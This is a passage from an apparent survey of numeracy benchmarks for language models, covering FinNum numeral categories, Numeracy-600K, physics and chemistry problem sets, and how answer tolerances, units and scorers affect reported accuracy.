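
A moving average is the average price over a recent period, which traders compare with the current price. None of the nine numerals has a dollar sign. The post's only dollar sign is in "$TSLA", a "cashtag" for Tesla's shares. A model has to use abbreviations such as "obj" and "res" to tell the prices apart, and identify 50 and 200 as numbers that aren't prices.

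### Seven categories and seventeen classes

Chen and colleagues sorted the numerals in such posts into seven categories and divided four of them further, for a total of 17 classes. The counts below are for FinNum 2.0, a corpus that Chen, Huang and colleagues prepared for a competition at NTCIR, a conference where teams work on shared tasks (*Overview of the NTCIR-14 FinNum Task*, 2019).

| Category | Finer class | Example | Numerals | Share |
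|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | Money | a loss of $3 billion | 736 | 8.3% |
| | Quote | $FB (110.20) | 1,033 | 11.6% |
| | Change | $AAPL -$3 today | 176 | 2.0% |
| | Buy price | long at 137.89 | 415 | 4.7% |
| | Sell price | sold at 36.50 | 135 | 1.5% |
| | Forecast | targets $14.35 | 355 | 4.0% |
| | Stop loss | stop: $17.99 | 35 | 0.4% |
| | Support or resistance | $46 breakout | 302 | 3.4% |
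| Percentage | Relative | down 1.64% | 767 | 8.6% |
| | Absolute | 23% of revenues | 346 | 3.9% |
| Option | Exercise price | $111 calls | 132 | 1.5% |
| | Maturity date | Apr. 22 calls | 70 | 0.8% |
| Indicator | None | 100 SMA | 216 | 2.4% |
| Temporal | Date | 06/30/2015 | 2,653 | 29.9% |
| | Time | 11 a.m. | 365 | 4.1% |
| Quantity | None | 3500 shares | 982 | 11.1% |
| Product or version number | None | iPhone 6 | 150 | 1.7% |

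An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price (the exercise price) until a set day (the maturity date). An exercise price therefore looks like a share price, and a maturity date looks like any other date. Support is a price at which traders expect a fall to stop, and resistance is one at which they expect a rise to stop.

### Which numerals are in the corpus

FinNum 2.0 uses posts from StockTwits, a site where investors share trading ideas. Two experts labelled the numerals, and the organisers kept only those the experts agreed on. The model receives a post and the position of one numeral, and must choose one of the seven categories or one of the 17 classes. The test set has 1,255 numerals.

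This version is easy to confuse with the earlier FinNum 1.0, because the dataset's web page lists the 2018 paper as the one to cite, and that paper's main table describes FinNum 1.0. (FinNum-2, with a hyphen, is a later competition on a different task.) Three experts labelled the 1,341 numerals in FinNum 1.0 and settled disagreements by discussion. Of these numerals, 14.7% are dates, 0.9% are stop-loss prices and 0.6% are maturity dates.

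Keeping only the numerals that the experts agreed on makes the test easier, because it removes the hard ones. In FinNum 1.0, all three experts agreed on 60.8% of the numerals, two of the three agreed on 32.9%, and all three chose different labels for 6.3%. On average, any two of them agreed about 72% of the time. If the experts behind FinNum 2.0 agreed about as often, the organisers discarded more than a quarter of the numerals. One post in the earlier version said that Apple "could be testing $425 in days". The three experts first labelled 425 as a quote, a forecast, and a support or resistance level, so FinNum 2.0 would have left it out.

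If 28% of numerals are disputed, a model that gets 87% of the agreed ones right but matches an expert on only half of the disputed ones would be about 77% accurate on all the numerals investors write. The filter may also have raised the share of dates, which are easy to agree on. But the share of percentages, which should also be easy to agree on, fell from 20.7% to 12.6%, so the two versions probably also differ in the kinds of posts they contain.

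According to National Taiwan University's *FinNum* page, each FinNum 2.0 record contains the post's identifier, the numeral and its labels, and users must fetch the text through StockTwits' programming interface. If writers have deleted posts, two testers may end up with different test sets. The test set has only six stop-loss prices, so losing two or three posts could remove half of them. Testers should therefore report how many numerals of each class they recovered and recalculate the majority baseline on those numerals.

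The records also list each numeral without its position in the post. One example on the page labels a 10 as "forecast", but the post contains both "$10 PT" (price target) and a web address that includes a 10. Another labels 28 and 2017 as dates but leaves two prices in the same post, $8.70 and $8.05, unlabelled, perhaps because the experts disagreed about them.

### The 2019 competition

Nine teams submitted 16 runs. Some used hand-made features, such as lists of keywords or the form of the numeral, and most represented the words and characters as vectors for a neural network. The winning team, Fortia1, combined a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the text, with part-of-speech tags and keywords. It also built its model for seven categories into its model for 17 classes.

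| System | 7 categories: micro F1 | Macro F1 | 17 classes: micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 36.6 | 7.7 | 28.0 | 2.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | 55.9 | 51.7 | 43.8 | 31.1 |
| DeepMRT, second place | 91.9 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 77.9 |
| Fortia1, first place | 93.9 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| WUST with BERT, after the results came out | 94.5 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 83.1 |

WUST's late BERT run, which the organisers described as the best, has a lower macro F1 than Fortia1 on seven categories. On 17 classes, its micro F1 is 87.25 and Fortia1's is 87.17, a difference of one numeral.

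The systems correctly classified about 90% of the monetary, percentage and temporal numerals. They tended to label a price as a quote when it was hard to classify. They also confused exercise prices with quotes and maturity dates with ordinary dates, and they had trouble with product numbers because many product names were rare or missing in the training data. Even Fortia1 correctly classified only 50% of the sell prices, three of the six stop-loss prices and five of the eight maturity dates.

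### How rare classes separate micro and macro F1

The four rarest classes in FinNum 2.0 are stop loss (35 numerals), maturity date (70), exercise price (132) and sell price (135), which together make up 372 numerals, or 4.2% of the corpus. Micro and macro F1 can differ widely when classes are this uneven.

Suppose a model labels all the other numerals correctly, but calls every maturity date a "date" and every numeral in the other three classes a "quote". Its micro F1 is the share it gets right:

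(8,868 − 372) / 8,868 = 95.8%

Macro F1 is the average of 17 scores. The four rare classes score 0. "Quote" drops to 87.2% because it now includes 302 numerals that don't belong there, and "date" drops to 98.7%. The other 11 classes score 100%:

(11 × 100 + 87.2 + 98.7 + 4 × 0) / 17 = 75.6%

The model's micro F1 fell by about four points and its macro F1 by almost a quarter. If its only mistakes had instead been labelling 372 ordinary dates "quote", its micro F1 would have been the same, but its macro F1 would have fallen by only 1.3 points.

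Macro F1 is also noisier than micro F1, because it depends heavily on a few items. If a system goes from three to four correct stop-loss prices out of the six in the test set, with no false alarms, its macro F1 rises by 0.8 points and its micro F1 by 0.08. BERT's 0.7-point lead over Fortia1 in macro F1 on 17 classes could therefore come from a single post.

### What the signs give away

A numeral followed by "%" is nearly always a percentage, so a model can often name the category without understanding much. Chen and colleagues tested each of their hand-written clues separately on FinNum 1.0. Clues such as month names and "p.m." gave an F1 of 83 for temporal numerals, and "%" and its variants gave 78 for percentages. F1 was much lower for indicators (42) and quantities (26).

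The same experiments show that a model can do the task without knowing any values, using only the surrounding words and the shape of the numeral. Before training, the researchers replaced every digit with the letter D, so that 8/17 became D/DD and 5,838 became D,DDD. Their best model still had a micro F1 of 67.6 on the seven categories, compared with 45.5 for always choosing the most common category.

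How much reading the task requires depends on the classes. A "%" leaves two of the 17 classes to choose from, but a "$" leaves at least nine (the eight monetary classes and exercise prices), so the 17-class version is more informative. A tester can also write a few rules based on the signs and date formats, run them as an extra baseline, and report the score separately for the numerals the rules get wrong.

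### Companies and claims

Knowing that a numeral is a price doesn't tell a reader what it is the price of. The FinNum-2 competition gave systems a post, a numeral and a cashtag, and asked whether the numeral was related to the cashtag. *Overview of FinNum-2*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, gives the example of a post that tells the oil driller $NE that "last time oil was over $65 you were close to $8". Both numerals are prices with a dollar sign, but only the 8 is related to $NE.

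About 77% of the pairs belong together, so always answering yes would give a macro F1 of only about 44. The run that came second scored 95.99 on the development data but 71.90 on the test data, according to *CYUT at the NTCIR-15 FinNum-2 Task*. The development data must have been much easier for that system, so development scores are not a reliable guide for this task. Some errors came from missing background knowledge. For example, in a post saying that young people won't spend $250 on jeans at Nordstrom, a system has to recognise that 250 is the price of the jeans, not of Nordstrom's shares. The example record that NTCIR publishes for this task includes the text of the post, unlike FinNum 2.0's, and the data are free.

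*NumClaim* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2020) uses Chinese reports by professional stock analysts rather than social media. The model has to decide whether a numeral is part of a claim, meaning an analyst's estimate. The 40 in "We estimate that the sales growth rate may exceed 40%" is in a claim, while the 20 in a sentence saying that audio and video products account for 20% is not. Of the 5,144 numerals, 23.8% are in claims. Two experts from the financial industry labelled the claims and the categories, with a kappa of about 0.9 for each. A third settled their disagreements, so the hard cases stayed in the dataset.

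Knowing a numeral's category helps with this task, because none of the 2,134 dates is in a claim. Training a model to predict the category as well raised its macro F1 on claims by 1.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the design, and the best model reached 82.6. Wording also helps, since "estimate" and "price target" mostly appear near numerals in claims. But wording caused errors too. One model seems to have taken the 8.0 in "lower than the original estimation +8.0%" for a new claim because of the word "estimation".

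FinNum-3 used NumClaim as training and development data and added a new test set, as well as English transcripts of earnings calls. In *Overview of the NTCIR-16 FinNum-3 Task*, Chen, Huang and colleagues report a best macro F1 for claim detection of 93.2 on the Chinese reports and 91.0 on the English calls. The best system for categories in the Chinese reports had a micro F1 of 94.7 but a macro F1 of 73.9. There are 12 classes, and the test set has only one numeral in the class "time", so missing it lowers macro F1 by 8.3 points and micro F1 by 0.02 points.

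The published counts for the Chinese test set also seem to contain a mistake. They put 1,369 of the 4,691 numerals in claims, including 362 in the class "change", which has only 18 numerals in the rest of the data. But the best system made about 220 errors, with a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 91.8% on claims, which is possible only if about 1,007 numerals are in claims. That is 362 fewer than the published count, so the 362 numerals in "change" were probably sums of money outside claims. If so, about 22.7% of the numerals in the whole Chinese set are in claims, not the reported 26.4%.

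### The size of a missing number

*Numeracy-600K* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can predict the order of magnitude of a hidden number, which is closer to a test of size than of kind. Its main dataset has 600,000 short market comments from the news agency Reuters, each with one numeral removed. At the time, an investor would have expected a number between 1 and 10 in "U.S. Q3 GDP rises __ pct" and a five-digit number for the Dow Jones index. Quantitative 101 includes this task.

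The eight classes depend on the number of digits before the decimal point:

| Missing number | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 23.24% |
| 1 to 10 | 37.53% |
| 10 to 100 | 25.36% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 12.21% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.12% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.29% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.23% |
| 1 million or more | 0.01% |

The classes are even more imbalanced here than in FinNum. The four classes for the largest numbers are half of the total but cover only 1.65% of the comments, so a model that never chose them could reach a micro F1 of 98 but a macro F1 of at most 50. The best micro F1 in 2019 was 80.2 and the best macro F1 was 64.7, from two different neural networks.

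Some comments don't contain enough information to determine the answer. A Canadian bond in one comment could have paid 0.75% or 2.25%, depending on the auction date, and the two rates fall in different classes. In another, a bank cut its price target for a company "to 8 from" a missing number. The right answer was 10, but the model chose the class for numbers from 1 up to but not including 10, probably because of the 8. A person who guessed 9 would also have been wrong.

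The models learned patterns specific to one kind of text more than a general sense of size. A model trained on market comments and tested on general article titles had a micro F1 of 31.4, below the 35.2 it would have scored by always answering "1 to 10". A model trained on the titles and tested on the market comments scored 25.6, against 37.5 for the same constant answer.

### Recent models

Most of the scores so far are from 2018 to 2022, so they are weak evidence about current models. The closest recent test, from *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses annual reports for 2025 from 90 companies, written in English, French or Greek. Models are given a passage or table with every number marked and asked to label the financial ones. Scored numbers fall into seven classes. Four are for sums of money, divided by whether the figure applies to a date or a period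 and whether accountants normally record it as a debit or a credit. The others are amounts per share, numbers of shares, and numbers that aren't financial values, such as years and percentages. The labels come from tags the companies put in their reports, and experts checked a tenth of the items.

| Model | Macro F1 | Macro F1, text passages only | F1 on debits over a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.4 | 86.9 | 85 |
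| Gemma 4 31B | 90.5 | 75.4 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.6 | 73.6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.1 | 72.4 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.9 | 71.9 | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.1 | 86.5 | 40 |
| Always the most common class | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0 |

Once these models had correctly picked out a financial figure, they identified it correctly as a sum of money, an amount per share or a number of shares at least 99.9% of the time. Most of their mistakes were about debits and credits, which depend on accounting rules. For example, cash coming into a company counts as a debit.

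Qwen3.8-27B scored low for a different reason. It reasons at length before answering, and on 31% of the items, mostly long tables, it didn't finish a valid answer within the 16,384-token limit. The researchers scored those items as if it had found no financial figures. On text passages it did about as well as Gemini, but there are only 156 of those passages, and seven are in Greek.

Peng, Giannouris and colleagues (2025), in *Plutus*, found much lower scores on sentences from Greek annual reports. Their five labels are monetary, percentage, temporal, quantity and other. Annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the labels are clear. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.28, GPT-4o 0.09, and eight smaller models 0.00. Some of the failures are probably due to format, because the models had to find the numerals as well as label them, and their spans had to match those of the annotators, who had marked only digits,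 decimal points and percent signs. GPT-4o-mini, though smaller than GPT-4o, scored 0.25. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Greek financial data, including 320 sentences from the same dataset, reached 0.70.

When there are thousands of possible labels, categorisation becomes a search task. In *FinTagging* (2025), models had to match numbers in company filings to concepts in the official list for American accounting, and the best accuracy was below 0.19. But each model chose from 200 candidates picked by a search program, and the right concept was among them only about a third of the time. No model could have scored much above 0.33, so the search program caused most of the failures.

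### Categories for other subjects

FinNum's classes don't carry over well to other kinds of text. They have no label for the age in "Joan, 43, had 70 shells", for example, but they do have one for stop-loss prices, which most ordinary writing never mentions. General schemes miss distinctions that matter in financial text. Chen and colleagues note that Sekine's 2008 set of labels for names and numbers would put both the 310 and the 239 in the Tesla post under "stock index", although one is a price the writer hopes for and the other is a limit on losses.

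Peng and colleagues' five labels are a reasonable starting point for a tester working outside finance, who can replace "other" with the roles that matter in the text, such as age, dose or address. It helps to write items in pairs that use the same numeral in two roles, with no sign that reveals the role, such as "Joan, 43, had 70 shells" and "Joan gave away 43". A model that uses only the numeral will get at most one of each pair right. With 50 items for each of the five labels, always giving the same answer scores 20%. The margin of error for a single label is about 11 points at an accuracy of 80%, so the test can still find a label that the model can't handle.

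## Physics and chemistry word problems

A physics or chemistry word problem requires the model to use the numbers in a text, whereas a numeral categorisation test only requires it to identify what a number is for. The problem gives the numbers but leaves out the scientific rule that connects them. The model has to know the rule, turn the problem into an equation and calculate the answer.

### NumGLUE's Task 2

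Mishra and colleagues created Task 2 because question-answering systems did badly on school science questions. Annotators wrote its 1,620 questions from a small set of principles, such as the conservation of mass in chemical reactions and speed = distance / time. One question asks how many units of H₂ must react with 2 units of C₂H₄ (ethylene) to form 2 units of C₂H₆ (ethane). The table shows the solution to this question and to a typical speed problem, in which a cyclist rides 1,800 m in 5 minutes and the model must find the speed in metres per second.

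| Step | Ethylene | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A reaction keeps every atom; H₂ contains two hydrogen atoms | Speed = distance / time; a minute has 60 seconds |
| Equation | 2 × 4 + 2x = 2 × 6 | Speed = 1,800 / (5 × 60) |
| Arithmetic | x = (12 − 8) / 2 = 2 | 1,800 / 300 = 6 m/s |

The answer to the ethylene question is 2, which is also the only amount the question mentions, so a model could get it right by copying. Starting from acetylene (C₂H₂) would prevent this, since turning 3 units of it into 3 units of ethane takes 6 units of H₂.

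Another question asks how many units of hydrogen it takes to make 10 units of water. Mishra and colleagues explain that each unit of water contains two units of hydrogen, which gives 20. But hydrogen gas consists of H₂ molecules, so a chemist counting molecules would answer 10.

On Task 2, GPT-3 had an F1 of 1 without solved examples in its prompt and 42 with examples from the same task. Humans scored 94.5. Always giving the most common answer scored 13.9 on Task 2 but 1.2 on the ordinary word problems of Task 8, so a few numbers probably account for many of Task 2's answers.

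Some of GPT-3's low score was probably due to how it formatted its answers. In a sample of errors from all eight tasks, Mishra and colleagues found that 34% of GPT-3's errors were correct answers followed by unnecessary text. If the share was the same in Task 2, GPT-3 would have scored about 62 with a scorer that ignored the extra text.

The researchers also tried supplying the missing rules. A search program added relevant facts and formulas from a collection they had built to each question before a smaller model answered it. The model scored 37.5 on Task 2 both with and without this help. It scored 38.8 when the program added information only to questions from the three tasks that seemed to need outside knowledge. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the extra knowledge helped on Task 2, but the gain is only about four of the roughly 324 test questions. The model had trained on more than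 1,100 Task 2 questions, which probably covered most of the rules.

In an appendix, they acknowledge that using so few principles led to "a fairly templated or uniform-looking dataset". Task 2 can therefore show whether a model can apply a few rules, but it is a poor measure of how much physics or chemistry the model knows.

### Later problem sets

Later test sets cover far more rules. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 869 problems from ten university textbooks, about two-thirds of them on physics or chemistry. Its creators chose problems that were hard to find online as text, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. This protection weakens over time. For example, *TIRE* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 492 formulas from SciBench's physics problems and used them to generate 4,011 training examples. These examples leave out the original questions, but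 a model trained on them has still practised SciBench's formulas.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, built AtmosCoder-Bench from 13 textbooks. When a book gave no answer, they accepted one only if three leading models had independently reached it, and people then checked it. The model being tested has to write a short program, and the scorer marks its output.

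*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses ten programs to generate its problems. Each program chooses realistic inputs for tasks such as working out a radiation dose, then calculates the right answer from the numbers printed in the problem. A secret key determines the test items, so if they leaked, a new key would produce a fresh test.

The main recent chemistry sets still rely on published material. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 problems from existing benchmarks and 100 from textbooks. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) uses online quizzes, Indian school textbooks and the 2020–2024 papers of an Indian entrance exam.

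| Set | Subject | Problems | Protection against leaks | Form of answer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Physics, chemistry, maths | 869 | Problems hard to find as text | One number, within 5% | 43.2% (GPT-4 with Python) |
| AtmosCoder-Bench | Atmospheric science | 436 | 1,730 versions with new numbers | Output of a program, within 5% | 97.6% (GPT-5.5) |
| MedPhysBench | Medical physics | 600 in the test | Secret key | Number with unit, within 0.5% to 2% | 99.3–100% (four models) |
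| QCBench | Chemistry | 350 | Search for phrases shared with three other datasets | One number | 46.8% (o3) |
| ChemPro | School chemistry | About 4,100 | Search for overlaps; GPT-4o tried to complete cut-off questions | Multiple choice, or one number within 10% | 76% (o1, hardest multiple-choice section) |

The SciBench score is from the first generation of GPT-4 and is now only of historical interest. Newer models have also overtaken the ones that produced the chemistry scores.

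*ScienceArena* (2026) covers thirteen science competitions, including the international physics and chemistry olympiads of 2025 and 2026, whose problems are too new for many models to have seen. The best of fourteen recent models earned scores equivalent to medals on several exams, but chemistry remained a weakness. In *FrontierScience* (2026), by contrast, models did better on olympiad chemistry than on physics. The difference may come from the figures and molecular structures in ScienceArena, which models often misread, according to medallists who reviewed the answers. GPT-5.2, then the best model in FrontierScience, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on research problems.

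### Checking the low physics scores

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six physics test sets on which leading models still seemed weak. The physicists attributed only 19 of 308 apparent errors to the models, and the rest to the scorer or to flawed questions or reference answers.

The table shows the average accuracy of two models before and after the corrections, and how many of the audited errors GPT-5.6 Sol had really made.

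| Set | Level | Questions, before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Claude Fable 5 (%) | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate | 100, 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 1 of 22 |
| PHYBench | Up to olympiad | 100, 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 3 of 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | Advanced | 100, 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 0 of 74 |
| HLE-Physics | Expert | 202, 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 8 of 98 |
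| CMT-Benchmark | Research | 50, 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 2 of 32 |
| CritPt | Research | 70, 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 5 of 26 |

The corrected scores are probably a little too high, particularly for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the first four sets, the physicists checked only questions that this model had failed in every attempt, and then dropped the flawed ones. Flawed questions stayed in if only Fable 5 lost marks on them, or if GPT-5.6 Sol happened to match a wrong reference answer. But the rise on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics is far too large for this to explain, and most of it came from marking.

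### Tolerance and rounding

Most scorers accept a numeric answer if it is close enough to the reference, so a loose tolerance can hide a physics mistake. One MedPhysBench task asks for the setting that makes a radiotherapy machine deliver a prescribed dose. The clinic has calibrated the machine at a point slightly further from the radiation source than the point it wants to treat, so the model has to apply the correction ((100 + d)/100)², where d is the extra distance in centimetres. If d is 1.5, the correction is 1.030, and leaving it out makes the setting 3.0% too high, which a scorer with a 5% tolerance would accept.

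If the right setting is 200, a model that forgets the correction answers 206. Whether that is right depends on the rule:

| Rule | Used in | Accepted answers | 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | ChemPro's strict score | 200 | Wrong |
| Within 1% of the reference | MedPhysBench, for this task | 198 to 202 | Wrong |
| Within 5% of the reference | SciBench | 190 to 210 | Right |
| Within 10% of the average of the answer and the reference | ChemPro's lenient score | 181 to 221 | Right |

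Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, left out this correction in 19 of 20 calculations. With a 5% tolerance, the scorer would have missed errors of this size.

A tolerance can also be too strict. One SciBench problem is to find the ratio of the energy a black body emits at 450 nm to the energy it emits at 700 nm, at 298 K. The reference answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, but Planck's law gives 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶ with standard values of the physical constants. The difference of about 1% probably comes from rounding in the textbook. A scorer with a 0.5% tolerance would mark a correct calculation wrong.

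The tolerance for marking an answer correct should never be tighter than the rounding error in the reference answer. Rounding to three significant figures can shift a value by up to 0.5%, and rounding to two by up to about 5%. The number of decimal places is a worse guide to the size of this error. For example, rounding 0.0124 to three decimal places gives 0.012, which is about 3% too low.

Tolerance can have a large effect on published scores. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Grok-3's accuracy on QCBench rose from about 38% at the strictest setting to 68% at the loosest. Ran and colleagues found that raising the tolerance from 5%, which already forgives most rounding, to 20% added only 2 to 3 points on an older set of atmospheric problems. A tester who reports scores at two tolerances can see how many answers were near misses, and should then read some of them.

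The tolerance also has to be relative to the size of the correct answer. The correct answer to one QCBench problem is 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and Google's Gemma 3 gave 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, which is about a thousand times too large. The two numbers differ by only about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴, so a scorer that accepted any difference below 0.001, for example, would mark Gemma's answer correct.

### Units, equivalent answers and credit for steps

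Nusrat's scorer converts each answer to the reference answer's unit before comparing the two. For the cyclist, it would accept 6 m/s, 360 m/min or 21.6 km/h, and reject 360 m/s. The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, but the scorer treats them as different quantities because the sievert accounts for how harmful the radiation is.

SciBench stores each answer's number and unit separately, with any power of ten in the unit, so 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m becomes 2.2 with the unit "10⁻³¹ m". If the prompt includes that unit, it reveals the answer's order of magnitude. If the prompt leaves it out and the scorer checks only the 2.2, an answer ten times too large can pass. A test of numeracy should compare the whole value, including the power of ten.

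Formulas are harder to mark than numbers. A PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P, with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference is √6P/18. These are equal, but the scoring program, which measured how much one expression had to change to become the other, gave no credit. Of the 56 PHYBench errors that Ansari and colleagues checked, 40 were marking errors like this one. Substituting a number for each letter is a simple safeguard. With P = 1, both expressions give 0.136.

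Scoring with another language model avoids many of these errors but introduces others. Xie and colleagues used xVerify, a small model trained to judge answers, and it accepted −34.2 from Grok-4 where the reference answer was 34.2. The question was about a change in free energy, where the sign shows which way a reaction tends to go. Several strong models scored higher with xVerify than with the researchers' rules. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the models could correct themselves, but a difference between two scorers can't show that, because xVerify judges finished answers and the models don't get a second attempt.

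Marking schemes that give credit for steps show how far a model got. ScienceArena uses detailed marking schemes for its olympiad problems. Its developers compared language models' marks with those of olympiad medallists, and two models stayed within one point of the medallists' total scores. *PhysElite* (2026) uses a simpler scheme for olympiad physics, which ignores intermediate steps and labels an answer "partially correct" when only some parts are right.

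The marking scheme in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives up to two points for correctness, plus one for using the right physical principle and one for the unit. The separate points distinguish a missing unit from a failure to use the right principle. However, full marks for correctness also require the unit, so a model that omits it loses two points. Testers who adopt the scheme should judge correctness on the value alone, so that a missing unit loses only one.

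### Splitting errors by cause

Reading a model's solution is the most direct way to find the cause of an error. *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, includes an analysis of 173 wrong answers. In 40, the model lacked the necessary knowledge and, for example, used the wrong law. In 28, it set up the problem correctly and then made an algebraic mistake. The rest had other causes, such as misreading a figure, making an unjustified approximation or answering a different question.

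Counts of each error type depend on how researchers label solutions with more than one error. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of research-level problems in theoretical physics, gives each wrong answer one main label, and conceptual errors take priority over calculation errors. A solution with the wrong formula and bad arithmetic counts only as a conceptual error, so the totals understate how often models miscalculate.

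Giving the model tools is one way to test for calculation errors. In one part of PHYRD, GPT-5.6 Sol made 9 calculation errors without tools and 2 with them, and its total errors fell from 21 to 12. Its conceptual errors rose from 2 to 4, but these numbers are too small to show that tools made its physics worse.

Tools can also replace one kind of error with another. In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right formula for SciBench's problem about the hot body but got the arithmetic wrong. When it wrote a Python program, it put one of the wavelengths in the numerator instead of the denominator. Across the SciBench textbook problems, calculation mistakes fell from 14.5% to 6.2% of GPT-3.5's errors when it used Python, but it made more mistakes in turning its solutions into code. These shares are approximate, because GPT-3.5 sorted the errors and human checkers discarded about a fifth of its labels.

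A more reliable method is to supply one missing piece at a time:

| What the model receives | Cyclist problem | Likely cause if this is the first version it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 1,800 m in 5 minutes, speed in m/s? | No error |
| The problem and the formula | Speed = distance / time | Missing knowledge |
| The equation with its numbers | 1,800 / (5 × 60) = ? | Wrong equation |
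| The same equation and a calculator | 1,800 / (5 × 60) = ? | Wrong arithmetic |

Testers should run each version several times, because a model may get a problem right on the second attempt by chance. *FormulaReasoning* (2024) is a convenient source of problems for this. It contains Chinese junior high school physics questions with solutions broken down into formulas, and it gives the value and unit of every quantity, so a tester doesn't have to write the later versions by hand.

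The formula version can't distinguish a model that doesn't know a formula from one that knows it but doesn't think to use it. Asking for the formula in a separate question helps. Nusrat's results show that a model can know a correction and still overlook its absence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna applied the distance correction in 17 of 20 of its own calculations, but when checking a colleague's calculations that omitted the correction, it accepted at least 16 of 20.

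Sometimes a model knows the formula and can do the arithmetic but doesn't finish the calculation. Ran and colleagues describe a kind of problem in which the size of an airborne particle depends on a correction that itself depends on the size. The solver has to guess a size, calculate the correction, use it to get a better size and repeat until the answer stops changing. Models that answered directly often stopped after one round, while those that wrote a program could finish.

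A tester can also identify many errors from the final number alone. Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist might make and wrote a function for each that calculates the resulting wrong answer. For the cyclist, 360 m/s would suggest that the model did not convert minutes to seconds, 0.17 that it divided time by distance, and 60 that it misplaced the decimal point. The functions take little computation to run on thousands of answers, but different mistakes sometimes lead to the same number, so a tester should check that each mistake gives a different answer.

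Once the tester knows why a model got a problem wrong, the remedy is fairly clear. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) describes a system that prompts a small model to reread a problem it misunderstood, gives it the right formula if it used the wrong one, and runs the calculation in Python if the arithmetic was wrong.

### Hard problems and number handling

A model can do well on hard physics problems without handling numbers well, because many of them contain few numbers. The rope problem, for instance, has no numbers to calculate with, and its answer is a formula. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also had tools when Ansari and colleagues tested them on the three hardest sets, so a program could do any calculation for them.

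Multiple-choice scores can overstate how well models calculate. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 atmospheric science problems, first with four options and then without. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but only 60.0% of its calculated answers were within 5% of the reference. Models often calculated a value that was far from correct and then picked the nearest option. Some of the gap came from faulty answers in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. When the researchers removed these templates, the gap shrank but remained large.

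Very high scores can also hide errors that matter. The four best models on MedPhysBench got at least 99.3% of the calculations right, but three of the five real errors they made between them were radiation doses wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error has the same effect on average accuracy as one just outside the tolerance, so testers should also report the size of the errors.

A low score on hard problems often has nothing to do with a model's skill with numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.0% on PRISM-Physics almost entirely because of faulty marking and flawed questions. Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction that the physics required, so the setting would have been wrong even if all its arithmetic was right.

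Even when the strongest models make real errors, they have often misread the question. One HLE-Physics problem asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers used in particle physics calculations. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, then gave 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 192. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in quantum field theory, where Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%. Weaker models mostly got the physics wrong, while stronger ones usually got it right but sometimes miscalculated, gave a familiar textbook result that didn't fit the question, or answered the wrong question.

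## Running the tests: answer format, reasoning and scoring

Faulty marking hid most of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on PRISM-Physics, and it can do the same on a simple addition test. An evaluator has to decide how to word the prompt, whether the model may reason or use tools, how to find the answer in its reply and how to mark it. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two models. Tests of bare number skills show this well because the correct answer to a question such as 744 + 543 is not in dispute.

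### Two broad tests of number skills

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, took 17 tasks from what Chinese schools teach about numbers:

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add, subtract, multiply and three kinds of division | 845 divided by 152 leaves 85 |
| Comparison | Pick the larger or the smaller number | The larger of 3/5 and 3/8 is 3/5 |
| Digits | Find, count or compare digits, give a number's length, add without carrying | 50404 and 97871 give 47275 |
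| Conversion | Change to a decimal or scientific notation, round to a few significant figures | 9/5 is 1.8 |

The test applies its tasks to integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation wherever this makes sense, which gives 41 combinations of task and number format. The numbers have up to 20 digits in harder tasks, such as multiplication, and up to 100 in easier ones. The length of a decimal is the number of digits on the longer side of the decimal point, so a "20-digit" decimal can have 40 digits in total. The test includes no negative numbers.

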